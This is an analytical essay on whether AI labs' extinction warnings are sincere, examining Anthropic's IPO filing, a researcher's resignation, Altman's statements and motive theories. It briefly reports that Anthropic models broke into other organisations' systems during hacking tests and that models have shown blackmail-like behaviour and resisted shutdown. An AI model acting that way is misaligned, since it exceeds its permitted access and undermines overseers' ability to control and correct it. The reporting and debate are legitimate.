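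Both rulings allowed investors to try to prove fraud, but neither found that the company had committed it. Other appeals courts, notably the Sixth Circuit, have been less strict, but Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, where the stricter court's rulings apply. Anthropic is also more exposed than Alphabet and Facebook were in one respect. Their shareholders were suing over regular reports, so they had to show that the companies had misled them knowingly or recklessly. Buyers who sue a company over its registration statement don't have to show this.

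Anthropic's lawyers evidently had this doctrine in mind. In the passage ABC News quotes, the company writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", not merely that they may be. It also writes that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

Mills also reports from the filing that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic also disclosed that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

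The company added that it found no evidence that the four models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. This statement is reassuring, and it is more credible than it would be in a press release, because investors could sue if an engineer had already reported such evidence. It also supports a less dramatic reading of the break-ins, in which the models pursued their assigned goal and ignored a boundary.

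The doctrine is harder to apply to the warning that models may advance faster than safety measures. In September Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). After a serious accident, a buyer might argue that "may" was misleading because models had already advanced faster than safety measures by October. Anthropic could answer that superintelligence didn't exist yet, and that Hubinger had called the risk from current models low. That answer seems good enough for now, but it will weaken as models improve. A company also has to keep its registration statement accurate until the SEC declares it effective, and Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week after the original.

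### No odds and no dates

Hubinger and Amodei had both publicly given odds of disaster, and Amodei had said that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. The passages about catastrophe that reporters have quoted from the filing contain no probabilities or dates.

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe risks, not to estimate them, and lawyers would probably advise against trying. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had written "we believe the chance is 10 per cent", it might have had to explain where the number came from, and Amodei has never offered more than personal judgement. Investors could also have compared the company's estimate with those its staff had given in public.

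Before the filing appeared, State of AI pointed out that Anthropic faced a difficult choice. If it described the danger as its staff did, it would give plaintiffs and hostile senators a signed admission. If it played the danger down, Hubinger would be on record contradicting it. The article predicted that the company would describe the danger as regulatory, reputational and legal risks to the business. Anthropic largely did, but kept the word "existential". It probably used the phrase "within our organization" to acknowledge that people like Hubinger are worried without adopting their numbers.

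Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had drafted a joke version of the risk factor, in which there was "no guarantee" that the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The joke commits the company to more than the real sentence does, because in the joke the company gives the warning as its own view and applies it to its own products.

### Credible, or empty?

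Anthropic's directors are liable for the filing, which arguably makes it the company's most credible warning, but some parts are more credible than others. Leaving a danger out can be expensive, while including one costs little, so the mention of existential risk is weak evidence that the directors think it likely. Investors have good reason to believe the filing's account of past events, because the company could be sued for getting them wrong and they are unflattering. The stolen password is therefore better evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's models are than the mention of existential risk.

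Disclosing a danger can also hurt the company, though. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic lists its own candour as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Politicians can use them too. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei after the filing to argue that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became "intertwined with the public capital markets". Investors still bought 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, and the price had risen 17 per cent by the end of the first day.

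Others think the legal form made the warning meaningless. Chakravorti mainly objects that harms to other people appear in the risk factors only as possible costs to Anthropic. In an example Ortutay quotes, the company warns that a serious accident with anybody's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Item 105 requires companies to describe risks this way, though it sounds callous. Anthropic was less constrained elsewhere in the document. Carpenter points out that one of its bluntest passages, about misaligned AI causing large-scale harm that its operators can't see or understand, is on page 186, well outside the risk factors.

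Fear of lawsuits gives Anthropic hardly any reason to get the probability of extinction right. Section 11 limits what a buyer can recover to the shares' offering price, here $83. A shareholder can't lose more than the whole investment, so human extinction and an ordinary bankruptcy count as the same loss, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. The company does have a legal reason to be careful about hacked systems, failed safeguards and new regulations, because any of these could lower the share price while shareholders could still sue.

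Both readings are therefore partly correct, but about different parts of the filing. Legal duty made the account of past incidents more trustworthy but did little for the claim about humanity, which is vaguer than what Amodei and Hubinger say voluntarily on stage and online. OpenAI may soon face the same drafting problem, since Semafor named two law firms that were already working on its offering documents in September.

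Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would report how its products harm people who don't own its shares. He notes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the public good, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. A member of the public who found the new statement misleading would have no such right, so Anthropic would have less reason to be careful with it than with its prospectus.

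## Do the warners say the same in private as in public?

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people "within our organization" had raised concerns about existential risk. Seven weeks before the filing, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused industry executives of sounding calmer in public than in private. If he was right, those executives believe the risk is greater than their public warnings suggest.

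### Jacob Coxon's accusation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had left Anthropic, about four months after joining it from OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes a post in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though they had admitted to him in private that they were afraid.

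He described his two employers differently. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks and race anyway. His charge of saying one thing and fearing another therefore seems to apply mainly to Anthropic, since people who haven't taken in the danger have little fear to hide.

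Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Within a few months he had decided that no private company could build this technology safely while competing with others, according to Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who interviewed him before he posted (PBS News Hour, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks*, 2026). This was more a prediction than a report of misconduct. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that his colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify continuing.

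He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He gave up the chance to own the shares, though some reports said he gave up the shares themselves. Because the company was about to sell shares to the public, leaving probably cost him a lot of money. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence about what executives say in private. He also kept his OpenAI shares, so he still had a financial tie to the industry, though he criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

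### Who agreed with him, and about what?

Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here", and in the same post put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports, however, that he stressed the risk from current models was low and his worry was the superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might produce.

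Hubinger's number also covers ten years, while Coxon's "end of the decade" was a little over four years away. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would come to about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. This isn't Hubinger's estimate, since he said "more than" 10 and may not think the risk is constant. But someone could agree with him and still think humanity would very probably survive the decade.

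Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He said that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He wrote that researchers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but have no way to robustly align them. The plan, insofar as there is one, he said, is to make AI systems so good at alignment work that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

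That remark is alarming if senior staff are more afraid because they know more. They may well see test results and plans that junior staff don't. But Anthropic's most senior people founded the company because they were already worried about AI, so they would probably be more afraid than a recent recruit even if they had learned nothing since. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the many lab veterans who bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right may still be wrong about what comes next. He thinks they overstate how much AI will gain from improving itself.

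Hubinger and Marks strongly supported Coxon's claim that people inside the labs believe AI could kill everyone. They gave much less support to his claim that executives tone this down, since both men did the opposite, stating their fears in public under their own names while still employed. Marks's comment about seniority comes closest to supporting the claim about executives, because he presumably learned how worried senior colleagues were by talking to them.

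Anthropic's official response sounded quite different from what its employees said, and is a fair example of the couching Coxon complained about. The company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". This doesn't contradict Hubinger, because a company can have stronger safeguards than its rivals and still have no idea how to control a superintelligence. But someone who read only the official statement would come away much less worried than someone who read Hubinger's post, even though both came from the same company in the same week.

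Dario Amodei then partly sided with Coxon. Paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that he told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him the same day as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI. This helps Coxon's case considerably, because a chief executive was saying that his own industry had misled people, though Amodei was not necessarily including himself.

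Amodei doesn't seem to have hidden the belief itself. Axios points out that the most influential people in AI had been stating similar odds for years, and Amodei had given his 25 per cent estimate on stage. Anthropic had written in March 2023 that no one knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly safe. Gizmodo notes that even Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believed.

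The software engineer Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, defends the researchers' sincerity on similar grounds. He writes that they have been stating this belief since the mid-2000s, when it was "complete science fiction to talk about AI at all". He finds the idea of extinction too silly to believe, so he isn't defending his own side. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear is invented, but it also makes the fear look less like a secret.

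### Was the post too vague?

Several technology journalists thought Coxon had frightened people without telling them anything they could use. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project that anyone could shut down. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted "terrible policy" as a result. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

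Krietzberg is right, but Coxon hadn't claimed to be exposing a crime. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, restates Coxon's argument more carefully. Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also said that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. No leaked email could prove that nobody knows how to control a future superintelligence. The best available evidence is the word of someone whose job is to find out how, and within a day Hubinger confirmed that Anthropic had no plan.

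The complaint that Coxon proposed nothing is also a little unfair. In his sixth post, which paddo quotes, he wrote that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He named no bill and gave no details, but his suggestion was more specific than most of what company leaders had said by then. Ramkumar told PBS News Hour that he also wanted the United States and China to coordinate a slowdown. Forlini, who doesn't think the post did more harm than good, suggests that a resignation with few details may make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they won't feel they have to prove everything first.

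The criticism is much stronger on private fear. Coxon named no executive and quoted no conversation. He could have protected his colleagues and still said how many people he had in mind, how senior they were, and whether they had spoken of a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent one. Without such details, readers cannot compare what these executives told him with what they told the press.

Some outside evidence supports him. Axios writes that its journalists had been talking for months to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who "sounded increasingly spooked and concerned". These sources are also anonymous, and frightened employees may be more eager to talk to reporters than contented ones. The same article calls the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate". Still, the journalists had no part in Coxon's resignation and had formed the same impression.

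Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere, and estimates in Interconnects that a "substantial group" of lab employees share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority. He also says that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts how they see technical progress. If people who spend all day together make each other more afraid, their private fear could be real and still be a poor guide to the danger.

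### How Sam Altman's wording has changed

Altman is a good test of the accusation because he has talked publicly about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. He first wrote about them before OpenAI existed, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

| Date | Occasion | What he said or signed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Personal blog | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
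| January 2023 | Interview with an investors' newsletter | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| February 2023 | Essay for OpenAI | OpenAI will "operate as if these risks are existential" |
| 16 May 2023 | Testimony to the Senate | His worst fear is "significant harm to the world" |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement | "The risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority |
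| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay | There are "serious challenges to confront along with the huge upsides" |
| July 2026 | Remarks to reporters in Washington | There is a "need to pace it" |

In the 2015 post, Altman wrote that a machine needn't be evil to kill everyone, and that more probably it would pursue some other goal and not care much about us either way. Ten years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He still put solving alignment first among the things to do, but he didn't mention extinction.

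His words became milder, but not steadily. He said "lights out" when ChatGPT was less than two months old, so having a product to sell can't be the whole explanation. About six weeks after *The Gentle Singularity*, he told a Federal Reserve conference that losing control of AI was one of his fears. He may also have changed his mind, as hundreds of millions of people were using his company's models by 2025 and no catastrophe had followed, which could reasonably have made him less afraid. But his position on regulation changed in the same direction as his wording. In 2023 he had suggested that the government license the most capable models, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

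In 2026 he sounded more worried again. Axios summarises him and other OpenAI leaders as saying in early September that AI was speeding into a "scary, uncontrollable phase", though these are the reporters' words. The phrase "need to pace it" is about policy and doesn't indicate how bad things could get. Comparing it with the 2015 post doesn't show whether he now thinks the danger is smaller or has found a more acceptable way to talk about it.

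Altman's Senate testimony is the most awkward case. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the sentence from 2015, suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that he had never said what it was. Asked again, Altman said his worst fears were that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, called this a lie of omission.

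That seems too harsh. Extinction is a significant harm, the senators had just heard Altman's own words about the end of humanity, and two weeks later he signed a statement that used the word "extinction". But when asked a direct question under oath, he gave a much weaker answer than he had in January. He avoided the strong words in front of his most powerful listeners, roughly as Coxon says executives do with the press.

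### Emails from Musk's lawsuit

Checking the accusation requires comparing the warners' public statements with their private ones. Some private statements are available because Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its purpose as a nonprofit, and the two sides made many of the founders' old emails public.

In May 2015, three months after his blog post, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI and said that they would support all regulation. He sounds no more frightened in the email than in the blog post. The blog post did not mention the plan to beat Google, but company leaders now make his argument for it openly.

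Musk's emails are similar. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That June an interviewer asked him on stage whether any particular company's AI worried him. "I won't name a name," he said, "but there is only one." He had been publicly calling AI an existential threat since 2014, so he was hiding only which company he feared.

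OpenAI's founders also wrote more plainly about power in private. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator if he chose. OpenAI expressed the same worry more mildly in its public charter seven months later, promising to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

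The largest gap between public and private statements concerns openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Within a month Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as they got closer to building AI it would make sense to be less open, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." Sutskever feared that sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power build an unsafe AI. But he also wrote that openness was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's founders let recruits and the public believe it would stay open when they already expected it to become less so, and they didn't disclose the safety concern behind that expectation.

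Testimony from the case shows a similar softening, in which OpenAI's independent directors received a much blunter accusation against Altman than the one they published. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever discussed a memo he had written for them in 2023, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". When the directors dismissed Altman that November, they said publicly that he was "not consistently candid in his communications". Altman was back within days, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

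In these documents, people were about as afraid of AI in private as they were in public, but they were more willing to name rivals, motives and culprits. That fits Coxon's word "couch" better than the idea that they were hiding their beliefs. But the comparison is limited because lawyers chose which messages to use, and most of the emails are eight to eleven years old, so they can't show what executives were saying at Anthropic in 2026. A private email also isn't always more honest than a public essay. Altman was trying to win over a rich man who was known to fear AI, which gave him a reason to stress that fear.

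### Should people who are afraid say so bluntly?

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour argued in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that people who soften their warnings are liars. They had met many people who thought all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly supported milder measures because they considered a stop politically impossible. The main such measure was responsible scaling policies, which are a company's own rules for when to slow down or add safeguards. These people told no outright falsehoods, but Leahy and Alfour hold that hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention.

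Their better argument is that people who keep quiet make it harder for others to speak up. If a hundred people privately want a stop and only two say so, politicians will conclude that the two are cranks. The other ninety-eight can then correctly say that they would look like cranks too if they asked for a stop, though their own silence created that risk.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised good objections. One pointed out that a person may want a minimum wage of $20 but campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and that this isn't dishonest unless he conceals that he would prefer $20. Another asked whether most people at the labs and the big funders really believed that progress should stop, and worried that anyone who disagreed would now be accused of "secret dishonesty". This second objection is serious because an accusation of hidden belief is very hard to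 disprove, since every denial can count as more hiding. Coxon's version of the accusation has the same weakness.

Leahy and Gabe called Paul Christiano's silence the loudest of all. But Christiano published his views on the same forum at about the same time, and they were roughly what Leahy and Gabe had guessed. He wrote that good scaling policies would help in the world as it was, but that a world united on reducing catastrophic risk could lower it much further with a long, well-enforced global pause.

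Nate Soares made a gentler case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners will treat extinction as an embarrassing idea if the speaker mentions it with an embarrassed laugh, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker plainly describes it as a serious problem that Nobel laureates also worry about. His evidence is mostly his own experience of talking to people, and those who agree to discuss extinction with him may be unusually open to the idea. His organisation, MIRI, follows his advice in *The Problem*, which says, without a "could" or "may", that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe".

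The first argument for restraint is that warners can lose credibility. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have brought up the episode ever since. Someone who warns about unlikely disasters will usually seem to have been wrong, even if he has judged the odds correctly. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction by 2036 is a little over 10 per cent, he will still most likely face ridicule in 2037. After a few such warnings, people may ignore one they should heed.

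In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He said they had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought this caused a backlash that polarised the subject and left politicians unable to act, although the real danger had come considerably closer. He asked people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable, and to admit that their worries might turn out to be groundless.

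He is probably right that apocalyptic language puts some people off, but the backlash had other causes too, including a new American administration keen to compete with China. Events in September also weakened his argument. The bluntest statement yet by a serving employee of his company didn't discredit its author, and within five days Amodei said publicly that he mostly agreed with the colleague who had resigned. Mowshowitz called the replies to Coxon a "preference cascade", in which people admit to a belief once they see that others share it. Leahy and Gabe had hoped for much the same thing three years earlier, down to the figure of more than 10 per cent. They had also hoped it would lead to a stop, which hasn't happened.

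A person can be blunt and uncertain at once, so uncertainty doesn't justify softening "extinction" to "significant harm". Someone who says "I think there's a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone" allows a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't, and is still much clearer about the danger than someone who says "AI poses challenges". Speakers who are unsure can give low odds or a wide range, and can say which systems worry them, as Hubinger did. Tone is a separate matter, and Amodei has a point there, since a calm sentence with a number in it is less likely to sound like a sermon.

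Company leaders could also have a commercial reason to soften their words, especially before a sale of shares. Outsiders cannot tell from a leader's words whether he softened them to keep politicians listening or to keep investors calm.

### Did climate scientists understate the danger?

There is some evidence that climate scientists have understated how much the climate would change. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, compared earlier projections with what had happened since. It found that scientists had been too cautious about several important effects, especially in the reports of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 2001, for example, the panel's central projections had the sea rising by less than 2 millimetres a year over a period in which satellites measured a rise of about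 3.3 millimetres a year.

One possible explanation for understated warnings is that good science encourages restraint and scepticism, so scientists want extra proof of an alarming result. They also know that critics will call them alarmists. Each of them may therefore lean slightly towards the less dramatic estimate without meaning to mislead anyone.

AI researchers also seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Hinton and Bengio both used to expect human-level AI much later than they do now, and in 2022 both the experts and the superforecasters gave too low a chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked against measurements in the same way, so forecasters may have underestimated AI's progress and still be far too pessimistic about the harm it will do.

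The study also offers little support for Coxon's accusation that executives know their own fears and choose softer words for the press. Brysse and colleagues compared published projections with measurements, not with what scientists said in private. Scientists who lean towards the less dramatic estimate may sincerely believe it, in which case their private views would be too mild as well.

Climate scientists and AI warners also write under different conditions. Hundreds of scientists draft an IPCC report and governments approve its summary line by line, so a frightening sentence needs the approval of many cautious people, while Hubinger could post his 10 per cent estimate without anyone's agreement. The climate finding probably applies best to documents that AI companies and their staff write jointly, such as the July petition, which refers vaguely to "emerging risks".

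## Do the warnings serve the interests of those who give them?

Jacob Coxon accused company leaders of sounding less afraid than they are. Most critics accuse them of the opposite, exaggerating the danger because they profit from it. Some say fear sells the product, others that it leads to rules that hold back competitors, or draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. A few think ideology explains the warnings better than money does.

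### Fear as advertising

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng explained how fear might sell AI. He wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, since anything powerful enough to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Warnings also bring a company very cheap publicity and let its founder promise that his product, unlike his rivals', will be safe.

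The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and turns them into fears. He mainly meant criticism by academics and journalists, but the effect should be much the same when a company criticises its own product. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signers were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight, though he told the magazine that most of them meant well.

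Investors have given the charge some support. In the week Coxon resigned, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, replied, "No." The article suggests that the danger even helps AI companies, because governments and businesses will have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that companies want this sort of attention while promoting a share sale.

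That mechanism works much better for some dangers than for others. A bank that fears AI hackers can buy AI to keep them out, but nobody can sell it protection against extinction. Predictions of mass unemployment are also good advertising, since many employers would want software that could replace half of all office workers. The data firm ION Analytics made a version of the charge about Amodei's warnings on jobs, arguing that the more investors believe them, the more Anthropic will be worth when it goes public. If companies were warning only to sell, they would probably talk about hacking and jobs and leave out extinction.

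### Rules that hurt rivals

Ng also alleged regulatory capture in his letter. He accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open models, which anyone can download and run.

The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have made this charge mainly against Anthropic. In October 2025 Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he had left that post and, Fortune (2026) reported, was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026), a profile in The Information, quotes the venture capitalist Bill Gurley calling Anthropic's campaign the "most aggressive" regulatory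 capture he had seen. Gurley added that people with a virtuous mission "can rationalize all types of behaviors".

The economics behind this are sound. If a compulsory safety test cost $20 million, a hypothetical figure, it would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annual sales, which outside firms estimated were running at about $70 billion a year in the summer of 2026. The same test would take half the annual sales of a start-up that sells $40 million a year. Limits on open models could help Anthropic even more, because free models compete with the ones it sells.

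In a long post on X in August, Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports slow the frontier labs and leave room for smaller rivals, because they exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training falls below a threshold (Shopifreaks, *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation*, 2026). He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but blamed the technology for this, because models improve as companies spend more on them (Ma, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, 2026).

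The exemption is a good answer to concerns about small start-ups, but a weaker one for a company just large enough to cross the threshold, which would face the same tests as Anthropic with a fraction of its income. It also does little for a large developer of open models, which can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Looking away from present harms

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues answered the pause letter with a statement. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploited workers. Gebru has since called talk of existential risk a diversion and pointed out that some of the people talking about it are also investing heavily in AI.

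The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch has published the fullest account of how such a diversion might work. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do the reverse and flood the debate with possible future dangers. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law about documented problems such as discrimination. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written, and she later pushed to weaken the act.

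Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that anyone planned this in a secret meeting. His best precedent is less convincing. He says Musk promoted the hyperloop, a hypothetical train in a tube, to stop California's high-speed railway, but California kept building the railway.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing the harm their products already do. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the calls to slow down came as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face are simpler explanations of the timing, and warning of extinction would be an odd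 way to calm people down about data centres.

### Belief instead of money

At the start of 2026, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, held a view close to the hype theory. In June Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, and Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accused the company of "doom trolling". He argued that companies that believe their warnings must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. He left out the explanation company leaders themselves offer, that a sincere person may keep building because he thinks someone worse would take his place. That argument has problems, but people can sincerely believe it.

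By September Newport had moved towards a different explanation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools, no guardrails and hardly any checks that runs unsupervised for days. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. Since money can't explain why they don't, he guesses that the reason is a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he borrows from the writer Adam Becker. On this view, the companies' founders see themselves as prophets of a superintelligence that will either heal the world or destroy it.

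Newport presents this as a guess, and parts of it fit the evidence. One major investor told The Information that Amodei is "more of a religious leader than he is a CEO", and employees call his twice-monthly talks "Dario's Vision Quests". Much of Anthropic's early money and talent came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest threats. But a former close colleague says that Amodei doesn't belong to the movement.

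The claim about revenue is much less convincing. The Information's profile attributes Anthropic's growth largely to models that complete complicated programming and cybersecurity tasks. Customers pay for agents that can work for a long time without help, and a company can't easily improve those without also improving the dangerous kind. Money may therefore explain much of what Newport attributes to faith.

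### Two replies from history

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's parliament that it is "demonstrably false" that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers were worrying about extinction decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca). Turing, Wiener and Good did publish their warnings long before either company was founded.

That rules out the theory that the companies invented the fear. They might still be using it. Krueger said that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, and he listed a "desire to make tons of money" among their reasons for continuing. But he thinks they are mostly desperate people who are a few years from building something that scares them.

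The journalist Garrison Lovely asked why so few technology companies spread fear of extinction if it benefits them. In late 2024, for Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, he looked up what the heads of the largest firms had said, and found that Musk was the only current leader among them who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also recounts that in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner and asked him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

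Zuckerberg evidently thought the warnings were bad for business, at least his own. Lovely's survey is therefore strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence against the claim that fear helps OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. One of Lovely's readers pointed out that companies have different strategies, so a firm selling access to a closed model may gain from warnings about open ones, while a firm that depends on open software gains from reassurance.

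### What each motive predicts

Sincerity, hype, regulatory capture and ideology can lead a company to behave in some of the same ways, but people argue as though any behaviour could show which is at work. Writing down beforehand what each would lead a company to do helps to tell them apart.

| | Sincere alarm | Hype | Capture | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Supports binding rules, even costly ones | Resists rules that would limit sales | Supports rules that cost rivals more | Supports rules that leave believers free to build |
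| Costly acts | Gives up money for safety, also in private | Gives up little, and only in public | Accepts costs that rivals must bear too | Gives up money but never the project |
| Timing | Warns more as evidence of danger grows | Warns more at launches and when raising money | Warns more when lawmakers are drafting rules | Warns steadily, whatever the evidence |
| Before a share sale | Keeps warning even if investors object | Says whatever raises the price | Keeps asking for rules that protect its lead | Keeps warning and keeps building |

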